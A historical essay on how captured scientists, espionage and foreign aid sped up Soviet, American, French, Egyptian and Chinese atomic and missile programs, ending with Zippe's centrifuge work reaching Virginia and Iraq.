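In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide. His experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium production reactor about 150 tons. The Soviet Union had hardly begun to look for uranium on its own territory. In 1943 it had ordered some from the United States, and Groves allowed a small shipment because a refusal might have revealed that the Americans wanted uranium too.

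The search teams in Germany solved the immediate uranium shortage. They found nearly 100 tons of uranium oxide at the Auer plant near Berlin. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, looked for more and learned that a company had stored some in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns with that name, and the two physicists found over 100 tons in the last one, in barrels at a leather tannery. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the teams had brought back a total of 300 tons of uranium compounds, which was roughly enough to start both reactors.

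The United States had tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium. Groves had the Auer plant bombed, and American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. But the next year Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains on East Germany's border with Czechoslovakia. By 1951 about 200,000 people in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, were mining uranium for the program.

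Several people have estimated how much time the Soviet Union saved through these transfers.

| What the Soviet Union received | Source of estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on the British and American programs | Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) | 2 to 3 years |
| Uranium found in Germany | Kurchatov, as Khariton recalled | About 1 year |
| Riehl's work on uranium metal | CIA | 6 to 12 months in metal production |
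| All German materials, equipment and expertise | Oleynikov | Up to 5 years |

All four figures are informed guesses. Oleynikov's is the hardest to accept, because he himself thinks the Soviet Union could have bought many of the things it lacked from the West, and the new mines would have ended the uranium shortage within a few years. He is right, though, that the Germans supplied much more than uranium, since almost every electronic component the program used in its first years came from Germany. Even Kurchatov's figure of one year may be too high for the program as a whole, because Holloway says it referred to the first experimental reactor.

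Plutonium was the slowest input. Fuchs described the design in June 1945. The experimental reactor started up in December 1946 and the production reactor in June 1948. The program didn't have enough plutonium for a bomb until mid-1949, and the test followed on August 29. Uranium supply mattered most at the beginning. Once the mines were producing, most of the remaining time went into building the production reactor and extracting plutonium from its fuel.

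It doesn't follow that the spies saved no time. Without them, the design might have been finished after the plutonium. Holloway judges that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, and in 1951 Khariton's team did test a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. Suppose that the design would have taken until 1951 without spies, and that the plutonium would have taken until 1950 without German uranium:

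without spies: max(1951, 1949) = 1951

without German uranium: max(1949, 1950) = 1950

without either: max(1951, 1950) = 1951

On these assumptions, the spies saved two years and the uranium saved one, but together they saved only two, so adding up the figures in the table would overstate the time saved. The calculation is oversimplified, because intelligence probably made plutonium available sooner as well. Still, uranium and plutonium determined the date of the 1949 test largely because the spies had already removed the design as an obstacle.

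### What stolen knowledge was worth to East Germany

We can't directly measure how much spies contributed to the Soviet program, because we can't rerun it without them. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures the value of stolen knowledge in a different setting, using the records of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

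The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, with keywords for each item. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed faster in sectors that had recently received more stolen information relative to their output. They measured productivity as output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it, and controlled for the initial size of the gap, each country's patenting and lasting differences between sectors.

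The Stasi might have concentrated on sectors that were about to change for other reasons, so the researchers looked separately at information from informants who were already in place in 1970 and at the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. The estimated effects were larger in both cases. They also found no consistent link between the stolen information and changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 countries that never received it.

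According to the published paper, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. In the working paper, East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989, so without espionage it would have been about 30 percent. This is a substantial gain for a small intelligence service, but it left East Germany far behind. The gap grew in computers and electronics, even though about two-thirds of the classified items concerned those fields.

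Stasi evaluators gave their top grade to only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed, but those items had by far the largest effect on productivity. Espionage also helped more in sectors already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could understand and apply what they received, as Kurchatov's physicists could in 1942.

Glitz and Meyersson also found that sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which they take to mean that espionage partly replaced East Germany's own research. Patents are an imperfect measure, since engineers may work hard to copy a Western chip and still have nothing new to patent. But the finding fits the historian Kristie Macrakis's account of the Stasi, in which East Germany put more and more resources into stealing technology and its own innovation suffered.

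## German rocket engineers in four countries

The Soviet Union collected German rocket engineers as well as atomic scientists, but it had to compete with other countries for the rocket engineers. They had developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at Peenemünde, a research center on the Baltic coast, and produced it at Mittelwerk, an underground factory in central Germany. Germany fired the missile at London, Antwerp and other cities from September 1944. After the war the best-known engineers went to the United States. Others went to the Soviet Union and France, and a few veterans of German rocketry went to Egypt about 15 years later.

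One body of expertise therefore ended up in four very different countries, which is nearly a natural experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the Americans had first pick and the Egyptians hired people whose wartime experience was getting old. The victors of 1945 also had captured rockets and documents to study. O'Reagan, who wrote a history of the Allied hunt for German technology, reports that the American program alone screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and institutes.

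### The United States and Operation Paperclip

Wernher von Braun, the technical leader at Peenemünde, chose to surrender to the Americans. His brother Magnus rode a bicycle up to an American soldier near the Austrian border and offered the group's surrender, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our German Scientists* recounts. One engineer explained that the group despised the French, feared the Soviets and doubted that the British could afford them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. On June 20, 1945, about 1,000 engineers and family members moved into the American-held zone, just ahead of the Red Army. American troops also shipped home parts for about 100 V-2s.

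Operation Paperclip brought German specialists of many kinds to the United States. Officials first planned to admit about 100 people and later approved about 700, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, puts the eventual number at more than 1,600. Von Braun's group had about 120 members.

Through Paperclip, the government wanted both to use German expertise and to keep it from the Soviet Union, as Physics Today's *Physicists as reparations* explains. The second aim became the main one as relations with Moscow worsened. An engineer could therefore be worth bringing over even if nobody had much for him to do, and the rocket group's first years look a bit like that. At Fort Bliss in Texas, its members helped the army launch captured V-2s and had little money for anything new.

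The army moved the group to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950, and the Korean War brought more funding. The Redstone missile, developed directly from the V-2, first flew in August 1953 and could carry a nuclear warhead about 200 miles. A modified Redstone launched the first American satellite in January 1958, and another carried the first American into space in 1961.

By then the Germans were running large parts of the American program. Von Braun directed the NASA center that developed the Saturn V moon rocket, and Kurt Debus, another Peenemünde veteran, headed launch operations at Cape Canaveral. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex* describes the group as replicating Peenemünde in the United States. Keeping the team together probably helped a great deal, because much of the skill needed to build a large rocket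 is in how specialists work together. But the first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, came from the air force and a private contractor, Convair, rather than from the German group.

### The Nazi records

President Truman's 1946 policy for Paperclip excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi. Von Braun had joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and had been a major in the SS. In 1947 the American military government in Germany assessed him as a potential security threat. The officials running Paperclip pressed for revised reports on specialists they wanted to keep, and by early 1948 von Braun had been reassessed as someone who might not be a threat.

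These officials could not claim ignorance, because Walter Jessel, a German Jew serving in the US Army, had helped vet the rocket team in the summer of 1945. The essay from Library of Social Science describes the early reports as remarkably accurate about the members' arrogance, duplicity and ideology. The journalist Linda Hunt later accused Paperclip's managers of bringing in committed Nazis illegally, against the president's orders, but the historian John Gimbel disputed that. Their dispute is about who broke which rule, and officials toned down the files whichever of them is right.

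The files mattered because the Mittelwerk factory had used prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp to build the V-2. About 20,000 people died at the camp, more than the missile killed in attacks. Arthur Rudolph, who managed V-2 production at the factory, later managed the Saturn V program. American investigators confronted him only after he had retired, and in 1984 he left the United States and gave up his citizenship rather than contest the case.

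The United States could have used the German engineers' skills and kept honest records. Defenders of Paperclip say that military need left no choice, which may justify employing the engineers but is a poor excuse for hiding what they had done. For decades the country honored some of them in public while survivors of their factory got no official account of what the engineers had done.

### Osoaviakhim and the Gröttrup group

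When Soviet troops took over Mittelwerk, they found it mostly abandoned, with key documents missing. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer, sent people into the American zone to offer rocket specialists good salaries, food rations and the chance to stay in Germany, which the Americans had refused them. Few accepted. The most important recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control system. The Soviets paid him $1,250 a month, gave him a house whose owner they had evicted, and put him in charge of hundreds of Germans. Their job was to reconstruct the V-2's drawings and restart production.

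The promise to let them stay lasted about a year. In May 1946 Stalin secretly ordered all ballistic missile work moved to the Soviet Union. Early on October 22, in Operation Osoaviakhim, soldiers woke German specialists in their homes and told them to pack. Smithsonian magazine reports that about 2,500 security officers took part and that 92 trains carried as many as 7,000 workers and relatives east. Only about 500 of them were rocket engineers or their relatives. When Gröttrup asked Dmitry Ustinov, the minister responsible for missiles, when they could go home, Ustinov joked that they could leave as soon as they could fly around the world in a rocket.

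Five years later Ustinov had to report to Beria on what the Germans had accomplished. *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria* (1951) listed their work year by year. In 1947 they helped restore the V-2's documentation, set up equipment from Germany and assembled ten rockets from German parts. They also gave "considerable help" with flight tests that autumn. The Soviet copy of the V-2, the R-1, flew in 1948 and entered service in 1950.

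Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, did not want to copy the V-2. He thought he could improve on it without the Germans, and he saw them as competitors. Stalin insisted on a copy first because he believed engineers would absorb foreign technology faster that way.

After 1947 the Germans mostly designed rockets that nobody built. Their G-1, also called the R-10, was meant to fly 800 kilometers, well over twice as far as the V-2. Korolev's rival R-2 had some of the same features, including a lighter structure and a warhead that separated from the missile. Korolev had factories and a test range, and his rocket went ahead. In December 1948 Gröttrup told visiting officials that further work on the G-1 made no sense unless his team could run experiments. The officials reviewed the project favorably but took no action.

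By then Soviet managers were moving the rocket engineers to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake about 200 miles northwest of Moscow. In October 1951 it housed 166 specialists and 289 family members, who could leave only for short periods and with an escort. The engineers' designs grew more ambitious even as their prospects shrank, and included a missile that would carry three tons for 3,000 kilometers. Ustinov judged it unwieldy and full of unsolved problems. The rocket institute near Moscow got more use from the simulators and measuring instruments the engineers made.

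Ustinov concluded that the Germans no longer gave substantial help because they had been cut off from modern science for so long. His own ministry had cut them off. This was a small loss for Moscow, since newly trained Soviet engineers had taken over key jobs. The first Germans went home in 1951, and Gröttrup followed in November 1953.

When the Soviet Union announced an intercontinental missile in 1957, a NATO official reportedly said, "We captured the wrong Germans." Chertok denied in his memoirs that German designers had contributed anything to this missile, the R-7. But Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, pointed out in 1997 that its conical shape closely resembled one that Gröttrup's team had proposed. According to a declassified history from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the captured weapons and scientists let the Soviet Union set up a missile program quickly.

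Chertok had national pride at stake, but Ustinov also thought that German help had mattered most at the start, and he was writing in secret, years before anyone argued about the R-7. He acknowledged, though, that Soviet designers had used some of the Germans' later theoretical and experimental work. The Germans probably saved the Soviet Union a good deal of time on its first missile and much less on the R-7.

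### France and the Véronique

France recruited roughly a hundred German rocket specialists, mostly on contracts, for an army laboratory that opened at Vernon, northwest of Paris, in 1946. They first planned a "Super V-2," which France abandoned in 1948 for a far smaller rocket called Véronique. According to Wikipedia's *Véronique (rocket)*, work formally began in March 1949, and the first full-scale rocket followed in May 1952. Véronique's main purpose was to test liquid-fuel engines, and its second was to carry scientific instruments to high altitude.

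This was a modest result compared with the Redstone or the R-1, but France had not asked for much more, because it was rebuilding after an occupation and had no nuclear warhead to put on a missile. The engineers worked openly enough with French colleagues to pass on their skills. Heinz Bringer, an engine specialist, stayed and became known as Henri. nachrichten.fr's *Im Schatten von Peenemünde* calls him a formative figure in French rocketry and notes that people seldom discussed the recruits' political pasts in public. In 1965 France became the third country to launch a satellite on its own rocket, which had a first-stage engine from Vernon.

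Not everyone stayed. Wolfgang Pilz, who had led propulsion work at Vernon, went back to Germany and then took what he knew to Egypt.

### Egypt's missile program

The Soviet Union refused Egypt's request for missiles, according to NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview*. Egypt then turned to a group at a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart, led by Eugen Sänger, where Pilz, Paul Goercke and Hans Krug headed departments. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, says these men felt underused in postwar Germany and approached Egypt themselves in 1959. By late 1961 they were recruiting about 35 experienced scientists and technicians, who got huge salaries and luxurious housing. Their designs drew on the V-2, the German Wasserfall anti-aircraft missile and the Véronique, so Egypt also benefited from research that France had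 paid for.

In July 1962 President Nasser announced four successful test launches of missiles that could supposedly reach anywhere in Israel. Israel had not expected this. A month later the Mossad, its foreign intelligence agency, copied an order from Pilz for the materials to build 900 missiles.

Egypt's missiles had no working guidance system. Hans Kleinwächter was trying to supply one from a laboratory in West Germany. In an estimate published in Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), American intelligence analysts expected that Egypt might deploy a few missiles by mid-1964. Each would carry at most 500 pounds, about a quarter of the V-2's warhead, and half of them would miss by more than five to ten miles. The analysts called the missiles' military value "trifling" and cited high costs, inadequate factories and a shortage of competent staff. A White House memorandum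 from March 1963, in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, had already described the effort as "far less menacing than the Israelis suggest."

The analysts were right. None of the three missiles Egypt planned became operational, partly because of guidance problems and partly because of mismanagement, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*.

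### Why the results differed

| Host | Engineers began work | First flight of a new rocket | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Redstone, 1953 | Entered service and launched a satellite |
| Soviet Union | 1946 | Test version of the R-2, 1949 | Entered service |
| France | 1946 | Véronique, 1952 | Research rocket |
| Egypt | About 1960 | Al-Zafir, 1962 | Never operational |

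The United States had the best German engineers but took eight years, while the Soviet Union took three with a weaker group. Only a few of Gröttrup's colleagues on Gorodomlya had worked at Peenemünde. The main difference was that Stalin badly wanted long-range missiles and built an industry for them, whereas the United States had bombers and overseas bases and saw less urgency until the 1950s. Once the United States spent heavily on missiles, its German engineers were able to contribute a great deal.

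Egypt had the shortest wait for a first flight, and its case shows that a first flight proves little. An experienced team can get a rocket off the ground with imported parts, but making hundreds of missiles that land near their targets takes precision factories and trained local staff, and Egypt had too few of both. The Soviet Union also began with serious gaps, but it had thousands of its own engineers who could learn from the Germans and then replace them. Moscow could therefore send its Germans home, while Egypt still depended on the people it had hired.

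Rehman draws on Paperclip and the Soviet round-up to argue that a country's handling of AI talent will be "far more consequential" than chip export controls or tracking computing clusters. The rocket cases only partly support this. They show that a few dozen experienced people can start a program years earlier than it would otherwise begin. But Egypt had such people and still failed because it lacked the industry, and the Soviet Union had the first intercontinental missile even though the United States had first choice of the German engineers.

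### What ended Egypt's program

Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, reasoned that Egypt would need the Germans until the guidance system worked, so he set out to remove them. In September 1962 his agents lured Krug to a house near Munich, drugged him and flew him to Israel. He was interrogated for months before Harel had him shot and his body dumped at sea. In November 1962 parcel bombs sent to the program killed five Egyptians and disfigured Pilz's secretary. The campaign is usually called Operation Damocles, and the Jewish Virtual Library article of that title also describes a failed attempt on Kleinwächter's life. Early in 1963 Swiss police arrested two men, one of them an Israeli, for threatening Goercke's daughter.

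The arrests made the campaign public, and Harel began leaking stories about the Germans to the press. The leaks clashed with Prime Minister Ben-Gurion's policy of friendship with West Germany, and Harel lost his job. In *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, Riemer and Podeh treat the publicity as an example of how such campaigns can fall short or backfire.

West Germany took a gentler approach and encouraged the engineers to come home to well-paid jobs. In late 1964, JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* carried unconfirmed reports that two of about ten rocket scientists had left and that 120 workers at an aircraft factory had given notice. The effect was not immediate. A few months later, JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reported that more than 120 new Germans were arriving, more than had left.

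In 1965, at least 80 Germans went home within five months, according to JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo Worked on Rockets*. Reports from Cairo attributed the departures to low morale after West Germany decided to recognize Israel, Egypt's shortage of hard currency for salaries, and the offers from German government and industry. Pilz declined to renew his contract and left in secret. According to JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts Seeks to Replace Them*, his lawyer then confirmed that no German held a senior post in the missile program.

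The timing suggests that the job offers did more than the killings to get the engineers to leave. The worst violence came between September 1962 and early 1963, yet about 500 Germans were still working on Egyptian rockets and aircraft in late 1964. Fear may have put off some potential recruits, and Krug gave his interrogators detailed information about the program. But most of the engineers left only when they could earn a good living at home and Egypt was struggling to pay them. JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt 500 Still at Work There* reports that Goercke's colleagues in Cairo denied that money was luring anyone away, though they had an obvious reason to deny it.

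The two campaigns are hard to separate completely because Israeli pressure gave the West German government a reason to act. The intelligence analyst Owen Sirrs credits both in a book reviewed in Middle East Quarterly (*Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East*, 2007). The Mossad's own historians were less sure how much credit their agency deserved. Oren (2022), in *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describes an internal study from 1982 whose author suspected that Israel had exaggerated the whole affair. The hunt for the Germans had also pulled Mossad staff away from spying on Arab governments.

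Job offers were cheaper and killed nobody, and Western governments later tried something similar with Soviet weapons scientists. But in Egypt the offers probably ended a program that was already failing. An American telegram of June 1966, which Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, mentions the program's "lagging progress" and Egypt's growing economic troubles. Nasser scrapped the program after the 1967 war with Israel, and Egypt turned to the Soviet Union for missiles.

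## Qian Xuesen's expulsion and China's missiles

China also got its first ballistic missiles from the Soviet Union, but unlike Egypt it was soon designing its own. Popular accounts, such as Goldsea's *How the US Gifted China with Its Top Rocket Scientist* (2026), give much of the credit to one engineer, Qian Xuesen, whom the United States deported in 1955.

Qian, whose name older sources spell Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States in 1935 to study at MIT. He then moved to Caltech, where he earned his doctorate in 1939 and became a protégé of Theodore von Kármán, a leading expert on aerodynamics. During World War II he did rocket research and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the army made him a temporary colonel, and he went to Germany with von Kármán to study German weapons research. He examined wind tunnels that inspired similar ones in the United States, according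 to *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, an extract from von Kármán's memoirs. He was also one of the first people to interview the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun after his surrender.

Qian then worked on *Toward New Horizons*, which *China's space development history* (Erickson 2014) describes as a blueprint for American air defense. So by his mid-thirties he had seen the best rocket research in two countries and had helped the United States plan what to do next.

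### The evidence against him

In the summer of 1950, FBI agents accused Qian of being a communist, and he lost his security clearance. Their evidence was that as a graduate student in the late 1930s he had been friends with several alleged communists and had gone to social gatherings that the FBI believed were meetings of a Communist Party unit. Qian denied the accusation. About two weeks later he announced that he was leaving for China for good, which made the FBI more suspicious.

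Customs officers in Los Angeles then seized eight cases of his papers. Krige (2018), in *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer*, points out that officials relied on the Neutrality Act, the Espionage Act and the Export Control Act of 1949, and that the seizure order did not mention communism. The officials treated his luggage as an export and claimed the right to hold unclassified technical papers as well as classified ones.

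Qi, in *Qian Xuesen*, recounts that the authorities also detained Qian for more than ten days at Terminal Island, near Los Angeles. The immigration service then held a hearing, accused him of concealing Communist Party membership when he returned from a visit to China in the 1940s, and ordered his deportation.

Historians have found little to support the accusations. Iris Chang, who wrote the standard English biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no evidence in Qian's immigration file that he was a communist or a spy. She concluded that the cases had held his unclassified personal library, but acknowledged that she had not seen his complete FBI file. The historian Zuoyue Wang also says there is no evidence that Qian spied for China, according to Persian Heritage's *Qian Xuesen*. The government never charged him with espionage. It is less certain that he never joined the Party,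 though surviving members of the Caltech group insisted that he had not.

In 1999 a congressional committee revived the claim that Qian was a spy. Its Cox Report, on Chinese acquisition of American technology, said the allegations "are presumed to be true" and that Qian had worked on the Titan intercontinental missile. Day's *A dragon in winter* shows that he could not have, because the air force awarded the Titan contract in October 1955, a month after Qian left the United States. Day suspected that the committee's staff had introduced the error, but *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) reports that a 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing also contained it.

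### Five years in Los Angeles

The government had ordered Qian to leave, but it would not let him go yet. His Caltech colleague Frank Marble says in Caltech Archives' *Frank and Ora Lee Marble Oral History Interview* (1997) that officials first wanted Qian to lose contact with classified work. Qian could not travel more than 25 miles and had to report to the authorities every month. A navy security officer told Marble that he could keep his own clearance only if he stopped seeing Qian socially. Marble ignored the condition, but many other colleagues avoided Qian.

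Qian kept his post at Caltech and worked "just phenomenally hard," in Marble's words. He wrote two books and many papers, and he supervised doctoral students.

Qian finally sailed in September 1955, while American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating over Americans captured in the Korean War. Most accounts describe his release as part of a prisoner exchange. Marble believed this but could not document it, and State Department records that were declassified later support it. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, said afterward that the talks had achieved little else, but that winning back Qian "alone made the talks worthwhile." Qian was wary of another seizure and took no technical papers with him.

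### The missile academy and Soviet aid

Qian arrived in China on October 8, 1955. In February 1956 he sent the leadership a proposal for an aviation and missile industry, and in May Zhou announced a decision to develop missiles. The Fifth Academy, China's missile research institute, opened on October 8, 1956, with Qian as director. The government transferred 30 senior specialists and more than a hundred new graduates to it from other institutions.

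The academy was still very inexperienced a year later. Wilson Center's *Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting of the Delegations* (1957) records Qian's description of it to Soviet officials in Moscow. It had 541 staff, about 400 of whom had left university that year or the year before. It had no finished high-speed wind tunnel, and its test range would not be ready until 1961.

The Soviet Union had been reluctant to help. When China asked for comprehensive missile aid in August 1956, Moscow offered little more than training, including places for 50 students. Shen and Xia (2012), who worked from Chinese and Russian archives, think Soviet leaders held back because they were pursuing disarmament talks with the West. Moscow later supplied two R-1 missiles, the Soviet copy of the V-2, which the Chinese considered out of date.

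The Soviet position changed in the summer of 1957. Nikita Khrushchev had just defeated his rivals in the leadership and wanted Mao Zedong's support. On October 15 Moscow signed an agreement to help China with nuclear weapons, missiles and aircraft. According to Erickson, China received 11 of the more advanced R-2 missiles and about 100 experts in 1957 and 1958. Schiller (2024), in *The Great Leap?*, adds that the R-2 came with 10,151 volumes of drawings and documents.

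China began copying the R-2 in 1958. Thousands of soldiers, engineers and graduates joined the program over the next few years, and by 1961 China had 14 missile factories with more than 15,000 workers.

### After the advisers left

Relations between Moscow and Beijing soon worsened. In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and by late August 1960 the Soviet advisers had gone home. Chinese leaders had expected this and had told technicians at the missile test base to learn everything they could from the advisers.

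The withdrawal came too late to stop the missile program. Seventeen days after the last advisers left, China launched a Soviet-built R-2 with Chinese propellant. On November 5, 1960, it launched its own copy, later named the DF-1. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* judged in April 1962 that both the missile and nuclear programs had probably been far enough along by mid-1960 to survive a complete halt in aid. The nuclear program suffered more because some of its essential equipment and designs had never arrived.

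Chinese engineers had not learned to design a missile by copying one. In February 1960 they had started work on the DF-2, a longer-range missile based on the R-2. Its first launch, in March 1962, failed because of flaws in the overall design. Qian flew to the test base to direct the investigation, and the academy afterward put much more effort into ground testing, quality control and making the parts work together. The DF-2 flew successfully on June 29, 1964, and all eight tests in 1964 and 1965 succeeded. It could fly about 1,050 kilometers, roughly the range Qian's delegation had requested in Moscow seven years earlier.

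Schiller suspects that Soviet engineers kept helping privately after 1960, partly because the improved DF-2A closely resembled the Soviet R-5M missile. This is possible, but two teams trying to extend the range of the R-2 could easily have ended up with similar missiles, and some of the Chinese engineers had studied in Moscow.

### How much one person mattered

Erickson follows Chang in crediting Qian with inspiring his staff, teaching them the theory they needed, finding ways around bureaucracy and setting the direction of the first generation of missiles. Qian also helped persuade China's leaders to put missiles ahead of aircraft. This mattered because China's bomber could not have reached Moscow or Washington, though the distances might have led other advisers to the same conclusion. Li Jin, who worked under Qian, recalled that "he got us the funding" and thought his most important contributions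 were his overall vision and his access to Mao and Zhou.

Much of this evidence comes from official Chinese publications and admiring colleagues. Kulacki and Lewis (2009), in *A Place for One's Mat*, warn that Chinese authorities vet histories of the space program for political reasons. Day notes that Chang herself found Qian's technical work in China hard to trace. His effect on the leadership is easier to believe because the timing supports it. Mao had approved a nuclear weapons program in January 1955, while Qian was still in California, so China would have wanted missiles sooner or later. But China decided to build them within eight months of Qian's return and only three months after his proposal.

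In a planning document from October 1956, a week after Qian became director of the academy, Chinese officials estimated how soon China could start developing and producing missiles if Moscow provided only training. Their answer was at least seven or eight years, which meant 1963 or 1964. With the R-2 and its documents, China began production work in 1958. The officials had a reason to be pessimistic because they were arguing for more Soviet aid, but even if they were wrong by a couple of years, the Soviet deliveries saved a lot of time that Qian could not have saved on his own.

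Qian also had experienced colleagues. Erickson reports that about a hundred other Western-trained Chinese experts returned around the same time. They included Yao Tongbin in materials, Zhuang Fenggan in aerodynamics and Yang Jiachi in automatic control. These experts could run departments and train the new graduates, which Qian could not have done alone for a staff of hundreds.

The bomb program depended even less on Qian Xuesen, who does not seem to have played a decisive part in it. One of its leaders was Qian Sanqiang, a physicist who had gone to France in 1937. Another physicist, Wang Ganchang, worked from 1956 to 1960 at the international nuclear research institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and became its vice director. Soviet scientists also taught in China. Shen and Xia report that the main Chinese physics institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team arrived in May 1957,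 and 6,000 when the team's leader left in November 1959. Many of the 6,000 must have had only basic training, but the institute still expanded quickly.

China's leaders protected the missile program even when the country could barely afford it. In early 1960 the military leadership ranked missiles ahead of the atomic bomb. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, the navy and several military regions gave missile scientists special food rations. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the program, made sure they spent five-sixths of their working hours on research rather than on political meetings or manual labor. Nasser also wanted missiles, but Egypt had no proven missile to copy.

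Qian also led China's satellite program, which makes it a useful comparison. In 1958 he headed the group that planned the country's first satellite, but it did not launch until April 1970. China had no foreign satellite to copy, and the project had a lower priority than missiles. It also had to wait for a suitable rocket and suffered badly from political campaigns. Qian's leadership did not make up for these problems, though the delay can't be blamed on any one of them.

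### Did the United States give China its missile program?

China's first missiles came from Soviet technology, so the claim that the United States gave China its missile program by deporting Qian is mostly wrong. The DF-1 was a Soviet R-2 built in China, and China developed the DF-2 from it. Moscow provided the R-2 because Khrushchev needed Mao's support. If Qian had stayed at Caltech, China would still have had the Soviet missiles, documents and advisers, as well as the other returnees.

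Without Qian, China's missile program probably would have started later and made more mistakes. The DF-2 took more than four years even with him in charge, and that was the stage when his ability to organize a large design project was most useful. But a nuclear missile also needed a warhead, and China did not test its first atomic bomb until October 1964, almost four months after the DF-2 flew. It then had to make a smaller version to fit on a missile, and first tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966. Delaying the DF-2 by a few months might therefore have made little difference to when China had a nuclear missile, but delaying it by several years would have made China wait longer for one.

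The deportation was still a mistake. Before the accusations, Qian had decided to stay in the United States and apply for citizenship. The government had no good evidence that he was disloyal, and it drove out an outstanding researcher and teacher who then spent his career working for a rival. The harm to American missile development was limited because von Braun's group and several large companies were already working on it.

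### Did holding him for five years work?

American officials justified Qian's long confinement by saying that any secrets he knew would no longer be valuable by the end of it. This was reasonable for specific secrets, because American missile technology changed a great deal between 1950 and 1955 and Qian saw none of the classified work. The Soviet Union had used the same method with its German atomic specialists.

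But China needed somebody who understood the science, could judge which projects were feasible and knew how to organize hundreds of engineers. It did not need the details of American missiles from 1950, since the Soviet Union soon gave it a complete missile. Qian lost none of these abilities in Los Angeles. He probably became more useful, because he spent the five years writing, teaching and doing research at one of the best universities in the world.

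Qian also kept learning from the United States after he left. In 1962 he recommended that China adopt PERT, a method of scheduling complicated projects that the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile in the late 1950s. He could not have brought PERT back with him in 1955, so he must have learned about it in China. Erickson says PERT gave China an advantage that even the Soviet Union lacked.

The confinement may have delayed China slightly in another way, because Qian could have spent five years training students if he had gone home in 1950. But he would have had much less to work with than he did when the United States released him, by which time China was nearly ready to use his skills. China was fighting in Korea until 1953, had not yet decided to build nuclear weapons and had no Soviet missiles to study.

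The officials also gave little thought to how the treatment would affect Qian. He had shown no real interest in politics before 1950, but in China he became a committed communist. Day thinks bitterness may have been part of the reason. When he left, Qian told reporters he would never set foot in the United States again, and he never did.

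## The gas centrifuge in Pakistan, Iraq and Libya

The Soviet Union kept foreign specialists away from secret work before sending them home, but this failed with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian on Max Steenbeck's centrifuge team. When he left in 1956, he probably knew more about centrifuges than anyone in the West.

The centrifuge had been more or less abandoned as a way to enrich uranium since World War II, as Wellerstein explains in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). It later became nonproliferation officials' main worry because a centrifuge plant is much smaller than the diffusion plants of the 1940s and uses far less power. The analyst David Albright, quoted in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, warned that a state could secretly buy what it needed and end up with "a small plant that's very hard to find." The same machines also make fuel for power stations, so any buyer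 can claim to want them for that purpose.

### Zippe in Virginia

Steenbeck settled in East Germany. Zippe went to West Germany, where the company Degussa agreed to pay him royalties on his design. Wilhelm Groth, the country's leading centrifuge researcher, was unimpressed by the design, but in 1958 the University of Virginia hired Zippe for $10,000 a year to reproduce his Soviet work for the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the American nuclear program. He had to do much of this from memory because he had left the Soviet Union without his notes.

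Zippe's contract let Virginia and Degussa exchange information about his work without limit. His managers knew the work was sensitive, and they classified some papers that fell outside the arrangement with Degussa. But they did not classify his final report, which he completed in July 1960. Zippe's American hosts also briefed Hans Kronberger, a research director at Britain's atomic energy authority, and encouraged him to try centrifuges again.

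The Atomic Energy Commission then told Zippe that centrifuge work would become secret and that, as a foreigner, he could no longer take part. The leading expert therefore left the country and went back to Degussa. The secrecy rule also came too late to retrieve the copies of his report that had already been distributed. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge program, wrote in his memoirs that he got one from an Italian on the original distribution list.

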